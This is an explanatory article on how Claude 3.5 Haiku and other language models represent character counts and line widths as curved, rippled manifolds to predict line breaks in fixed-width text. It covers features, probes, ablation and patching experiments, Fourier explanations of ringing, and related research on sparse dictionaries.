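# How language models count characters and break lines: curved representations of count and position

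## The line-breaking task and what the model has to work out

In fixed-width text, every line ends at or before a set number of characters. The data used to train language models contains a good deal of it, including source code, chat logs, email archives, scanned articles and court rulings. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. When it continues a fixed-width document, it must predict the line breaks as well as the words, and the right place for a break depends on a character count that its input doesn't include.

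In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the company released in 2024, breaks lines. Most of the detailed evidence on the mechanism comes from this one study of one model, though there is some work on open-weight models too.

### Why tokens make it hard

Someone writing a birthday card can see the edge of the card coming, but a language model can't see where a line will end. It receives text as tokens, which are chunks that are often a word or part of a word. Each token arrives as a single integer that doesn't indicate the token's length, so the integers for "called" and "a" don't show which word is longer. Counting tokens isn't enough to measure a line, because their lengths vary a lot. The average is about four and a half characters, but ten tokens might fill thirty characters or sixty.

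At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including the newline. Near the end of a line, the newline competes with the word that would otherwise come next.

The paper's running example is a sentence about engineers who have ruled out gallium, with an intended line width of 50 characters. Its third line so far reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", ends the sentence, so it needs 10 characters, counting the space before it and the full stop after it. Only 8 remain on the line, so the right prediction is a newline. Claude 3.5 Haiku assigns the newline a probability of 0.79.

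The archival version of *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) also gives this prompt with the atomic number 50 instead of 13. The character count is still 42, but the metal is now tin, which brings the line only to 46, so the word fits and the model should produce it. The layout is the same in both prompts, and whether to break the line depends on which element has which atomic number. A model that counted perfectly but knew no chemistry would still get one of them wrong.

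The model also has to infer the line width, which is 50 in this example, from earlier lines. Each finished line gives only a range for the limit, because its last word fit and the next word did not. The first line has 49 characters, and adding a space and "the", the first word of the second line, would have brought it to 53. The limit is therefore between 49 and 52, and the second line is shorter, so it doesn't narrow the range. A newline is the best guess here, but the visible text doesn't guarantee it, because "aluminum" and its full stop would just fit at a limit of 52.

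Gurnee and colleagues studied how the model approximately uses the lengths of preceding lines, but did not try to establish whether it makes the best possible use of such bounds. They also set aside many less common complications in punctuation and tokenization. For example, if the source document used a proportional font, its line breaks depended on width in pixels, which a model could in principle try to infer.

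### The test text, and how well the model does

The researchers made their own test documents because natural documents have unknown line widths and their writers break lines for reasons other than width. They took a varied collection of prose, removed every newline, and inserted new ones at the last word boundary that kept each line within *k* characters. They did this for 28 widths, from *k* = 15 to *k* = 150 in steps of 5.

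The researchers' example is the opening of the Gettysburg Address at *k* = 40. The first line has 34 characters, because adding "fathers" would have brought it to 42. The second line fills all 40. Line lengths therefore vary even though the rule is fixed, and a model that copied the length of the previous line would often break in the wrong place. Such text is useful because the researchers can calculate the true character count, line width and number of characters remaining at every token, then compare those numbers with what is happening inside the model.

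Gurnee and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on 200 prose sequences at widths from 20 to 140 characters in steps of 20, recording the probability of the newline and how often it was the model's top choice. The model adapts to every width, and by the third line it predicts newlines at the correct positions with high probability. Some error would remain even with perfect counting, since the model may predict the wrong next word, and that word may differ in length from the correct one.

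Even a small model can learn this skill. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, looked for the separate skills that make up a language model's ability. They took the smallest model in the Pythia family, with 70 million parameters (19 million without the tables that convert between tokens and vectors), and chose 10,000 tokens that it predicted confidently and correctly. For each token they computed the gradient, the direction in which a training step on that token would push the model's parameters. Tokens with similar gradients presumably rely on the same internal mechanisms, so the researchers grouped the tokens by that similarity.

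One of the resulting groups consisted of newlines in fixed-width text. Gurnee and colleagues call it one of the "top 400" clusters, which is a little misleading because 400 is the number of clusters that Michaud and colleagues told the algorithm to produce, not the result of a ranking. The result suggests that line breaking is common and useful enough in training text for a very small model to learn it. Michaud and colleagues had filtered out tokens that the model could predict by copying a three-token sequence from earlier in the document, though they describe that filter as "not a very comprehensive" one. They also say that their method groups the model's behaviour but does not explain how the model produces it.

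### The parts of a transformer

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the standard design for language models. Most researchers describe the internals of transformers using vocabulary from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

The model first looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector, or list of numbers. The vector then passes through a series of layers, each of which adds something to it. The running total at a token position is called the residual stream. Layers use it to pass information to one another, and it performs no computation itself. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can store different information in different subspaces. A subspace is a set of directions within a larger space, as a floor is a two-dimensional subspace of a room. What a layer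 writes to a subspace stays there unless a later layer removes it. The model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

Layers contain two kinds of component. Multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, work on one token position at a time. Attention heads move information between positions, and since a character count has to combine facts about many tokens, heads do much of the work in this story. Each head does two separable things:

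- The QK circuit decides where to look. The head turns the residual stream at the current token into a query and the residual stream at each available position into a key, and takes the inner product of the two. A large inner product means a lot of attention.
- The OV circuit decides what to bring back. It transforms the residual stream at the positions attended to, and adds the result, weighted by attention, to the residual stream at the current token.

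In symbols, write $x_i$ for the residual stream at the current token and $x_j$ for that at the current or an earlier token. Leaving aside a scaling constant and some normalization, the attention score is

$$s_{ij} = x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j .$$

The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one, and the head adds $\sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V\, x_j$ to the stream at token *i*. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ belong to the QK circuit, and $W_O$ and $W_V$ belong to the OV circuit. Training sets all four matrices.

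The separation matters for line breaking because the QK circuit can compare a quantity stored at the current word, such as the character count, with one stored at an earlier newline, such as the length of the line that ended there. Some heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku make this comparison.

### Tools for looking inside

Individual entries of the residual stream rarely mean anything by themselves, so researchers look for meaningful directions instead. One way to find them is sparse dictionary learning, which trains a second network to reconstruct the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) from a very large set of directions, using only a few at a time. A direction found this way is called a feature if it is active on a recognizable kind of input. No one specifies beforehand what the features should represent. Gurnee and colleagues used a set of 10 million features for Claude 3.5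 Haiku.

To build a probe, a researcher first picks a quantity, such as the character count, and then trains a simple classifier or regression to read it from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in some form, but the model may not use it, or may store it in a different form from the one the researcher assumed.

Principal component analysis (PCA) helps show how the model represents character count. Averaging the activations over all tokens at each count from 1 to 150 gives 150 points in a space with too many dimensions to draw. PCA finds the orthogonal directions along which those points vary most, in order of variation. If a few directions account for nearly all the variation, plotting the points along them shows what shape the points make.

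To test whether the model depends on such a shape, researchers have to interfere with it. In ablation, they remove a component or a subspace and measure what the model does worse. If removing the supposed "character count" directions damaged predictions of every kind of token equally, the label would be wrong, or at least incomplete. In patching, they replace activations with those from another input or with an average. For example, they can leave the text unchanged but, at the end of the aluminum line, subtract the average activation for 42 characters and add the average for some smaller count. They then check whether the newline becomes less likely.

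### How the researchers found the mechanism

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism without features, using only probes and patching, but made little progress. They did this partly to test whether features were useful.

The researchers say they were probing for the wrong quantities. They had not yet separated the character count from the line width, and they trained probes for quantities such as a combination of current token position and width, which the model does not represent cleanly. They also looked in the wrong place, because they did not expect the model to store the width only at newline tokens. Finally, their first probes were one-dimensional regressions, which assume that a quantity grows along a straight line, but the model represents its character count on a curve. These errors are specific and plausible, but this is the team's own account of a single project,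 and Anthropic develops feature methods, so it is not a controlled comparison of probes and feature methods.

The researchers started with an attribution graph, using a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). The method replaces parts of the model with more interpretable components trained to approximate them, and runs the resulting "replacement model" on a single prompt. The graph has a node for each important active feature and links that show how strongly one feature excites or inhibits another, through to the predicted token. The graph is an approximation, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes such graphs as only "(partially)" revealing a model's steps. It is still a very good way to learn which quantities to look for.

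In the graph for the aluminum prompt, features for the lengths of individual tokens feed into features for the character count (42) and the line width (about 50). The model combines these into features for the characters remaining (about 8). Separately, it has already activated features for "aluminum", the word it is about to produce. Features late in the model combine the characters remaining with that planned word and, because the word is too long for the space, raise the probability of a newline.

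The graph also indicated where the model compares the character count with the line width. Several links ran from the previous newline towards the prediction of a new one. When the researchers broke down the attention behind these links, the strongest feature at the previous newline was active when the previous line had been 40 to 60 characters long. The strongest feature at the current token was active when the current line had reached 35 to 50 characters.

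Even with the graph, the researchers found the features confusing at first, because dozens seemed related to newlines or wrapped text, and reading examples of text that activated them did not show how they differed. In the rewrapped prose, the researchers knew the true counts at every token, so they could plot each feature's activity against the character count or the line width and see which quantity it followed and over what range. The ranges overlapped, so several counting features were often active together at different strengths. This made the researchers suspect that the features were pieces of something continuous.

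## How the character count is represented

In Claude 3.5 Haiku's residual stream, the vectors for different character counts lie on a curve that twists through about six dimensions. They would lie on a straight line if the model moved a fixed distance along one direction for each character. A linear regression can still predict the count accurately. When Gurnee and colleagues fitted one to the residual stream after layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at zero), it accounted for 98.5% of the variance in the count (R² = 0.985).

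Both findings can be true because a linear regression only needs one direction along which the count rises steadily. It ignores whatever the vectors do in other directions. On a spiral staircase, height alone is enough to work out how many steps someone has climbed, even though the stairs wind round. The simplest curve of this kind is a helix, where the vector for count *c* is

$$x(c) = (\cos \omega c,\ \sin \omega c,\ \kappa c).$$

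Here $\omega$ sets how fast the curve turns and $\kappa$ sets how fast it climbs. A regression that divides the third coordinate by $\kappa$ recovers *c* perfectly, while the other two coordinates trace a circle. Haiku's curve is less regular, but the principle is the same.

An R² of 0.985 leaves 1.5% of the variance unexplained, which is a typical error of about five characters for counts spread evenly from 1 to 150. That error is larger than the margin in the aluminum prompt, where the word is only two characters too long to fit.

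Some of the confusion arises because "linear" has two meanings, which Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) distinguish in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. The multi-dimensional features they study are linear in that each lies within a small flat subspace, but they don't lie along a single line. Haiku's character count is also linear only in the first sense.

### Ten features with overlapping ranges

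In the attribution graph for the aluminum prompt, two features active on the final word, "called", seemed to respond to character counts of 35–55 and 45–65. These ranges are rough, since the count at "called" is 42, which is outside the second range. To find more such features, Gurnee and colleagues computed each feature's average activity at each character count and found ten features whose averages varied smoothly and by a large amount.

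Each of the ten features is active over a limited range of character counts. Its activity rises to a peak and then falls as the next feature's activity rises, so two features are active for most counts. The ranges widen as the count increases, so the features distinguish low counts more precisely than high ones.

Ten features can represent 150 counts because their strengths matter, as well as which of them are active. Each feature has a direction in the residual stream, called its decoder vector. To reconstruct an activation, the dictionary multiplies each decoder vector by its feature's activity and adds the results. Where two neighbouring features are active, their contribution is

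$$\hat{x} = f_i\, d_i + f_{i+1}\, d_{i+1},$$

where $f$ is a feature's activity and $d$ its decoder vector. When only the lower feature is active, the point lies along $d_i$. As the count rises, $f_i$ shrinks and $f_{i+1}$ grows, so the point moves towards $d_{i+1}$. The ratio of the two activities fixes the position between them.

The path between two decoder vectors bends because the activities rise and fall roughly like sine waves. If the two vectors were perpendicular and the activities were $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, the point would travel along a quarter of a circle. If one activity fell at a constant rate while the other rose at the same rate, the point would move in a straight line. Neighbouring decoder vectors in Haiku aren't perpendicular, so the real arcs aren't exact quarter circles.

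### A curve in six dimensions

The researchers also looked for the curve without using features. They averaged the layer 2 residual stream at each of 150 character counts and ran PCA on the resulting mean vectors. The top six components explain 95% of the variance and span what the researchers call the character count subspace. The curve through the mean vectors looks like a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three.

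This curve is called the count manifold. It is one-dimensional because the count alone fixes a position on it, although the curve twists through six dimensions. "Manifold" has a strict definition in geometry, and nobody has shown that the curves in language models meet it. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) say in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that the word is partly convention and "partly hope".

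The 95% describes variation among the 150 averages, not among individual tokens. Averaging removes most of what doesn't change with the count, such as the meanings of the words, so the six dimensions may hold only a small share of the activation at any one token. It also keeps anything that tends to change with the count. For example, a count of 140 can occur only in documents at least 140 characters wide, and it usually comes many tokens after the last newline, so the mean vector for 140 could also carry some information about width and token position.

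A comparison with the ten features is some evidence that the curve isn't an artefact of averaging by count. The researchers rebuilt the activations from those features alone, averaged the results and plotted them in the same six dimensions. The rebuilt curve follows the original closely, with slight kinks near the decoder vectors. The researchers used character counts to make the original curve and to choose the ten features, but the dictionary had learned those features without counts.

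The researchers also trained 150 logistic probes, one for each count from 1 to 150, which together assign a probability to every count. After layer 1, the probes have a root mean squared error of 5 characters. This suggests that the representation itself is somewhat noisy at this stage, which fits with the wide ranges of the features. Six principal components capture 82% of the variance in the probes' weights. Each probe's response falls as the count moves away from the probe's own count, then partly recovers at greater distances. This effect, called ringing, comes from squeezing the curve into few dimensions.

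The features, subspace, curve and probes all describe the same thing, but each gives the count in a different form and is useful for different work:

| Description | Where the estimate of the count appears | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Ten features | In which features are active, and how strongly | Finding the mechanism |
| Six-dimensional subspace | In the activation's projection onto the subspace; nearby projections mean similar counts | Causal experiments |
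| Curve | In the nearest point on the curve to that projection; the length of the projection indicates confidence | Understanding how the model builds and transforms the count |
| 150 probes | In a probability for each count | Analysing individual attention heads |

### Does the model use this representation?

To find out whether Haiku uses the count as well as storing it, Gurnee and colleagues ran an ablation and a patching experiment.

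For the ablation, the researchers set to zero the part of one early layer's activations that lay in the count subspace, which is spanned by the top principal components of the mean vectors. They then measured how much the loss rose. Loss is high when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. As a control, they removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. Removing the count subspace had a large effect on loss only when the next token was a newline.

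This is good evidence that later parts of the model depend on something in the subspace to predict newlines, but depend on it little for other tokens. The contrast between newlines and other tokens is more informative than the random control, because a few random directions hold very little of an activation with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Removing them would do little harm under almost any theory of how the model works.

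Experiments that remove a subspace may also remove features other than the intended one, because models can store more features than they have dimensions by letting features share directions, which researchers call superposition. Gurnee and colleagues raise this problem but argue that it is less serious here because the count subspace is active so often that it is a poor place to store anything else. The small effect on other tokens supports their argument. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a similar result from the same test in another model, where removing the count subspace at layer 5 greatly increased line-breaking errors, while removing random directions did not.

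The ablation can't show that the model uses the curve's shape, or even the count specifically, because it removes the whole subspace, including any other quantity stored there.

The patching experiment is more precise. At "called" in the aluminum prompt, the researchers replaced the mean vector for 42 characters with the mean vector for another count *c*:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a_{\text{original}} - \mu_{42} + \mu_{c}.$$

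They did this at three adjacent early layers, for many values of *c*. They also altered the previous word, "also", because the attribution graph showed that position features had an influence there too. To keep the two words consistent, they always gave "also" a character count six lower than the count for "called".

A model that relies on this count should write "aluminum" if *c* is 40 or less, which leaves room for the word and its full stop, and break the line if *c* is greater. Substituting the mean vectors changed the model's decision about whether to break the line, even when the researchers changed only the part of the activation in the six-dimensional subspace.

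Unlike ablation, patching shows that putting a different count into the subspace is enough to change the prediction when the text stays the same. However, the test uses only one prompt, and the mean vectors may carry other quantities that correlate with the count. The test also uses only points already on the curve, so a model that treated the 150 points as separate labels, without representing which were neighbours, could pass it.

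Tests of points between the averages would help here. Bhalla and colleagues ran such tests for other concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. They moved activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and the model's output probabilities changed smoothly. In Haiku, the better evidence that the shape matters comes from the attention heads that shift one curve along another to compare the count with the line width.

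### Features or a curve?

Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two views of the same object, and their experiments give no reason to call either false. They prefer the curve where it is available because it is simpler. A description based on features breaks the model into many pieces that each interact with many others. If ten count features interacted with ten line-width features, there would be a hundred pairs to track, whereas a single rotation of one curve can describe the whole comparison. The researchers call the extra complexity of the feature description a "complexity tax".

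But the simpler description is harder to find. The researchers could plot the count manifold because they knew which variable to plot it against. Most concepts in a language model don't come with a known variable, and they concede that their success with counting does not give them a general procedure. They would like methods that find curves automatically.

Sparse dictionaries don't do this by themselves because training penalizes them for each active feature. Engels and colleagues illustrate the effect with a circle. Two directions are enough to span the circle, but both would be active at almost every point on it, so the dictionary tends to learn many directions instead, each active on a small part of the circle. The same reasoning fits Haiku. Six directions would span the count subspace, but most of them would be active at nearly every count, whereas only two or three of the ten features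 are active at any given count.

Engels and colleagues also give a test for whether a multi-dimensional feature is a single feature. They call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or parts that are never active together, such as separate directions for each breed of dog. By this standard the character count looks irreducible, because one number determines all six coordinates. To search for irreducible features, they grouped dictionary directions that pointed in similar ways and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two open-weight models, they found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year. Wes Gurnee co-wrote both this paper and the one on Haiku, so the two papers are not fully independent.

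#### Could a dictionary waste its features on one curve?

If dividing a curve more finely always describes it a little better, a larger dictionary might use its extra features on curves it already covers. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, studied this possibility in sparse autoencoders, the most common kind of sparse dictionary. They trained small autoencoders of several sizes, including 4, 8 and 24 features, to reconstruct points on a circle. The loss kept falling as more features divided the circle into smaller arcs, and it levelled off only after dozens of features.

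They then worked out when this would become a serious problem. Suppose that the *i*-th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a concept falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when the dictionary spends *n* features on it. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, a dictionary with *N* features finds a number of concepts that grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)},$$

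so the share of features that find something new shrinks towards zero. In a simulation where only the most common concept was a manifold, a dictionary with 100 million features found just 3 million concepts. Whether real dictionaries behave this way depends on quantities that the researchers didn't know. When they used artificial manifolds whose points also varied in their distance from the origin, the problem disappeared: the loss stopped improving early and the dictionaries did not divide the shape more finely.

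Haiku's count manifold doesn't seem to have this problem. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes learned count features with very similar ranges, including the gradual widening. They hypothesize that the start of the line anchors the features, because the count can't go any lower there. Another possible reason, suggested by the artificial manifolds, is that the count's projection also varies in length.

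However, three features in one dictionary all cover counts of roughly 20 to 45. One is active at all line widths, another responds more strongly on wide lines, and the third responds more strongly to tokens near the end of the line. This splitting reflects line width or distance to the boundary, rather than a finer division of the curve by count. Describing Haiku's features as a single row of ten that each respond only to the count is therefore a simplification.

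#### How well do dictionaries recover curves in general?

Bhalla and colleagues tested this more broadly. They say a dictionary *captures* a manifold if a small, fixed group of features, no larger than the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, can reconstruct every point on it, and *tiles* the manifold if different features cover different regions. They trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and, for each manifold, added features one at a time to see how many they needed to reconstruct it. The reconstructions kept improving well past the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, then levelled off. The autoencoders had preserved the geometry but spread it over many partly redundant features. On the manifold for years, some features responded to the final digit and so became active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

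Haiku's ten features are a comparatively clear case, which may be partly because the researchers knew what to look for. When the variable is unknown, researchers have to work out which features belong to the same curve. Bhalla and colleagues found that grouping features by similarity of direction, as Engels and colleagues had done, worked poorly. Grouping them by how often they are active together or separately worked better, although this comparison covered only three manifolds with three features each. Changing one feature at a time often works badly as an intervention because, on their account, it pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it. Gurnee and colleagues avoided that problem by swapping whole mean vectors.

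Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend the use of discrete features in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They argue that representations are built from a fixed set of basic features, which dictionaries recover more fully as they grow. They tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors for purposes such as search. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 features had close matches in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. In one case, a broad feature seemed to split in mid-sized dictionaries, but the effect disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use more features at once. This suggests that some splitting comes from forcing a dictionary to be too sparse.

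Under this theory, Haiku could have a set of discrete count features, and the curve could be just what their overlapping activity looks like in a plot. The stability of the features across dictionary sizes fits this reading, but it is weaker evidence for discreteness here than it would be for unrelated concepts. Peng and colleagues' proof that the basic features are unique assumes that they can occur in every combination, up to a limit on how many are active at once. Count features can't, because a line can't be both 30 and 120 characters long.

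Other researchers have started to design tools that can represent a whole curve as one unit. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) introduced the block-sparse featurizer, which does this by switching small groups of directions on and off together. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a similar approach. On artificial manifolds, one of its groups responded across an entire feature that standard autoencoders had divided into regions.

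Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, measured the difference on an artificial set of 64 straight and 64 curved features. Individual features from a standard autoencoder recovered the originals with an average R² of 0.36. Grouping the features after training raised this to between 0.60 and 0.65, but one of the two grouping methods reached only 0.41 when the original features tended to occur together. The block-sparse featurizer scored 0.77 whether or not the features tended to occur together. It still split some curves between two blocks, even though the researchers had matched its sparsity to the data and given it twice as many blocks as it needed. Individual features are expected to score low because a single direction can't follow a curve, so the comparison with grouped features is fairer.

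### The comparison with place cells

Gurnee and colleagues compare the count features to place cells, which are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular area. The combination of cells firing indicates the animal's location, much as the combination of active features indicates the character count. Features for higher counts cover wider ranges, similar to how animals perceive larger numbers less precisely.

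The researchers call the analogy to place cells imperfect. A place cell is a physical neuron that an experimenter can record, whereas a count feature is a direction that a dictionary learned under a penalty for using many features at once. Engels and colleagues' argument about circles implies that such a penalty would produce localized features even from a smooth curve. The division into separate ranges may therefore come as much from the dictionary as from Haiku. The widening is harder to attribute to the dictionary, because the 150 probes also show it, and the researchers trained those without a dictionary.

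## Why the curve ripples

Haiku could in theory store the character count along one direction, or give each of the 150 counts its own direction. Gurnee and colleagues argue that both options have serious drawbacks, and that a curve through a few dimensions is a good compromise. This compromise would also explain the ripples.

### One dimension, 150 dimensions or a few

Suppose the model moved a distance $\delta$ along a single direction for each character. $\delta$ would have to be large enough to keep noise from blurring 41 into 42. The vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1, and such a wide range of lengths causes problems in a transformer.

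Normalization makes this worse. Before a layer reads the residual stream, the model rescales the vector to a standard length, so its direction is mostly what matters. Points along a straight line can differ in direction by at most 180 degrees, however long the line is, and the points furthest out are closest together in direction. For example, if the rest of the vector is perpendicular to the count direction and has length $75\delta$, the angle between counts 149 and 150 is about a fifth of the angle between counts 1 and 2.

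Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would keep the counts well apart, but it would use 150 dimensions of a space that also has to hold everything else the model represents about the text. The vector for 41 would also be no more similar to the vector for 42 than to the vector for 141, so an estimate off by one character would be as bad as one off by a hundred.

On a curve that bends through a few dimensions, all the vectors can have similar lengths, neighbouring counts can be similar but distinguishable, and distant counts can be far apart. If this argument is right, a smaller range of numbers should need fewer dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues found that the number of characters remaining, which has a smaller range than the count, does occupy a smaller subspace.

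### Where the ringing comes from

Imagine a designer who wants 150 vectors of length 1, each similar to its near neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. To keep the mathematics simple, let the counts form a ring, so that 150 is next to 1. The similarity between counts *i* and *j* then depends only on how far apart they are:

$$X_{ij} = f(i-j),$$

where *f* is high near zero and falls quickly to nothing. Each row of the matrix *X* is the row above it moved one place along. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant.

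The designer can get exactly these similarities with 150 dimensions. If there are fewer, the approximation that has the smallest total squared error keeps only the eigenvectors of *X* with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix multiplies by a constant, called its eigenvalue.

The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are waves. Applying the matrix to a list of 150 numbers replaces each number with a weighted sum of all of them, using the same pattern of weights at every position. If the list is a cosine wave, the result is a cosine wave of the same frequency with a different height. Each frequency *m*, meaning *m* full cycles around the ring, therefore gives a cosine and a sine eigenvector with the same eigenvalue:

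$$\lambda_m = \sum_d f(d)\cos\frac{2\pi m d}{150}.$$

These waves are called Fourier modes. (The constant mode and the fastest one have no partner.) If the designer keeps a few frequencies, the vector for count *c* gets two coordinates for each of them:

$$\sqrt{\lambda_m}\cos\frac{2\pi m c}{150}, \qquad \sqrt{\lambda_m}\sin\frac{2\pi m c}{150}.$$

Up to a scaling constant, the inner product of the vectors for two counts a distance *d* apart is

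$$\sum_m \lambda_m \cos\frac{2\pi m d}{150}.$$

The cosines all equal 1 at distance zero, so their sum peaks there. Further away, a full set of waves would cancel out and leave a similarity of zero, but a few waves can't cancel everywhere, so the similarity falls below zero and then rises again. This is the ringing seen in Haiku's probes, and removing the high frequencies from a sharp pulse produces it too. Gurnee and colleagues demonstrated this ringing by reducing a 150-dimensional matrix of this kind to its top five eigenvectors.

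#### An example with three frequencies

Suppose the designer keeps frequencies 1, 2 and 3 and weights them equally, which takes six dimensions. The similarity at distance *d* is

$$s(d) = \frac{1}{3}\left(\cos\frac{2\pi d}{150} + \cos\frac{4\pi d}{150} + \cos\frac{6\pi d}{150}\right).$$

A single frequency needs only two dimensions and arranges the counts in a plain circle. The two arrangements compare as follows:

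| Distance between counts | Similarity with one frequency | Similarity with three frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.67 | −0.08 |
| 35 | 0.10 | −0.39 |
| 50 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| 75 | −1.00 | −0.33 |

Similarity on the plain circle falls steadily all the way to the opposite side, so it doesn't ring, but the circle separates nearby counts poorly. Two counts that differ by 5, the typical error of Haiku's probes, are 0.21 apart on the circle and 0.45 apart on the three-frequency curve. Both curves lie on a sphere of radius 1, but the three-frequency curve is about 2.2 times as long because its faster waves cover more distance per character. It has to ripple to fit the extra length onto the same sphere, and as a result the representations of counts 50 apart are more similar than those of counts 35 apart.

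Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) proved in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* that if the cosine similarity of nearby points on such a curve depends only on the distance between the values they represent, then length along the curve is proportional to that distance, however the curve bends. In the three-frequency example, each character covers about 0.09 units of length at any count.

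They also suggest another reason why a model might bend its curves. Much of what one layer reads from another is a linear projection. A projection of a simple arc can recover the value itself, but recovering its square, cube and higher powers as well requires a curve that passes through more dimensions. They show that *p* + 2 dimensions are enough for every polynomial up to degree *p*. This is a working hypothesis about what is useful to later layers, and they did not test which functions those layers compute.

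Their tests on real models also show that evenly spaced values need not be evenly spaced along a curve. In GPT-2, the representations of the years 1900 to 1999 lie on a curve in nearly perfect order, but later years are further apart. The fit reached a correlation of 0.99 when the researchers measured each year by the logarithm of its distance from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release. Haiku's count features widen as the count rises, so character counts are probably not evenly spaced along its curve either.

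### Points on a sphere

Gurnee and colleagues also produced ripples without starting from a matrix. They simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, ordered in a loop so that the sequence had no ends. Each point attracted the six nearest points on either side of it in the sequence and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve, and their similarities showed two rings.

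The force law printed in the paper's appendix doesn't quite match this description, possibly because of a misprint. In that law, the attraction falls to zero at the third neighbour and becomes repulsion from the fourth to the sixth.

Narrowing the zone of attraction made the curve bend and ring more, and so did adding dimensions. Extra dimensions add rings, even if ringing comes from a lack of dimensions, because they make room for faster waves. In the matrix version, the rings disappear only when there are enough dimensions to reproduce the intended similarities exactly.

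In three dimensions, the points formed a curve like the seam of a baseball. Gurnee and colleagues note that Modell and colleagues had found the same kind of shape for colours, dates and years.

The simulation shows that ripples can arise whenever many ordered points have to share a few dimensions. The researchers chose the simulation's forces, so it doesn't show that training Haiku involved similar ones. By "optimal", they mean that rippled representations are best for this physical model or for the squared error in the matrix version, neither of which measures how well a model predicts text. The simulated curves also generally lack a linear map that slides the whole curve along itself, which Haiku's attention heads rely on. The Fourier curve has such a map, so it is the better model of Haiku.

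### How well the Fourier curve fits Haiku

To test the Fourier description, Gurnee and colleagues compared it with PCA on Haiku's count curve. PCA sets the upper limit on explained variance, and the Fourier components explained at most 10% less. The researchers consider this quite close, since waves with fixed periods repeat at the same rate across all counts and can't account for the widening at higher counts.

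The researchers also trained separate probes after each of the first four layers and looked at their similarities around counts of 30, 60, 90 and 120. With each layer, the central peak became narrower and the secondary rings higher. The derivation predicts both changes, because a narrower *f* gives more weight to the faster waves. This is a more demanding test than the comparison with PCA because it examines how the curve changes as the estimate improves.

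The ring is a simplification because it places counts of 150 and 1 side by side, although they are very different. A linear readout from a closed ring has to build a steadily rising count out of waves, then drop suddenly from 150 back to 1. With three frequencies, its R² can be at most about 0.83. The linear regression described earlier reached 0.985 on Haiku. That regression could use the whole residual stream as well as the six count dimensions, but the gap suggests that the real curve is open, with its ends apart.

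### Do the waves come from the training text?

The capacity argument starts from what would be useful to the model. Another explanation starts from the statistics of text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied word embedding models, which are simple models that give each word a vector based only on how often pairs of words occur near each other. These models learn the top eigenvectors of a matrix that is approximately

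$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words *i* and *j* occur together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the probabilities of each word.

How often two months occur together depends mainly on how many months apart they are. The part of the matrix that covers the months is therefore close to circulant, and its eigenvectors are waves. The slowest pair of waves arranges the months in a circle, and the faster ones add ripples. The algebra is the same as before, but the similarities now come from text instead of being chosen by a designer.

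Karkada and colleagues also worked out the case of a sequence with two ends, such as the years of history. They assumed that the tendency to occur together falls exponentially with distance. The result is an open curve made of waves whose amplitudes are

$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2 k_n^2}},$$

where $k_n$ is the frequency of the *n*-th wave and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the tendency falls. Slow waves have the largest amplitudes, so a two-dimensional plot shows a simple open loop and the ripples appear only in further dimensions. When $\sigma$ is small, the slowest wave has a period slightly longer than the whole range, which may be why a period of about 155 characters fits the count curves in some open-weight models.

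These predictions agreed well with word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with the internal representations of large language models. The circle of months remained even when the researchers removed all data on how often months occur together. They attribute this to the many other words associated with particular seasons. "Ski", for example, occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and such differences can be enough to arrange the months in a circle.

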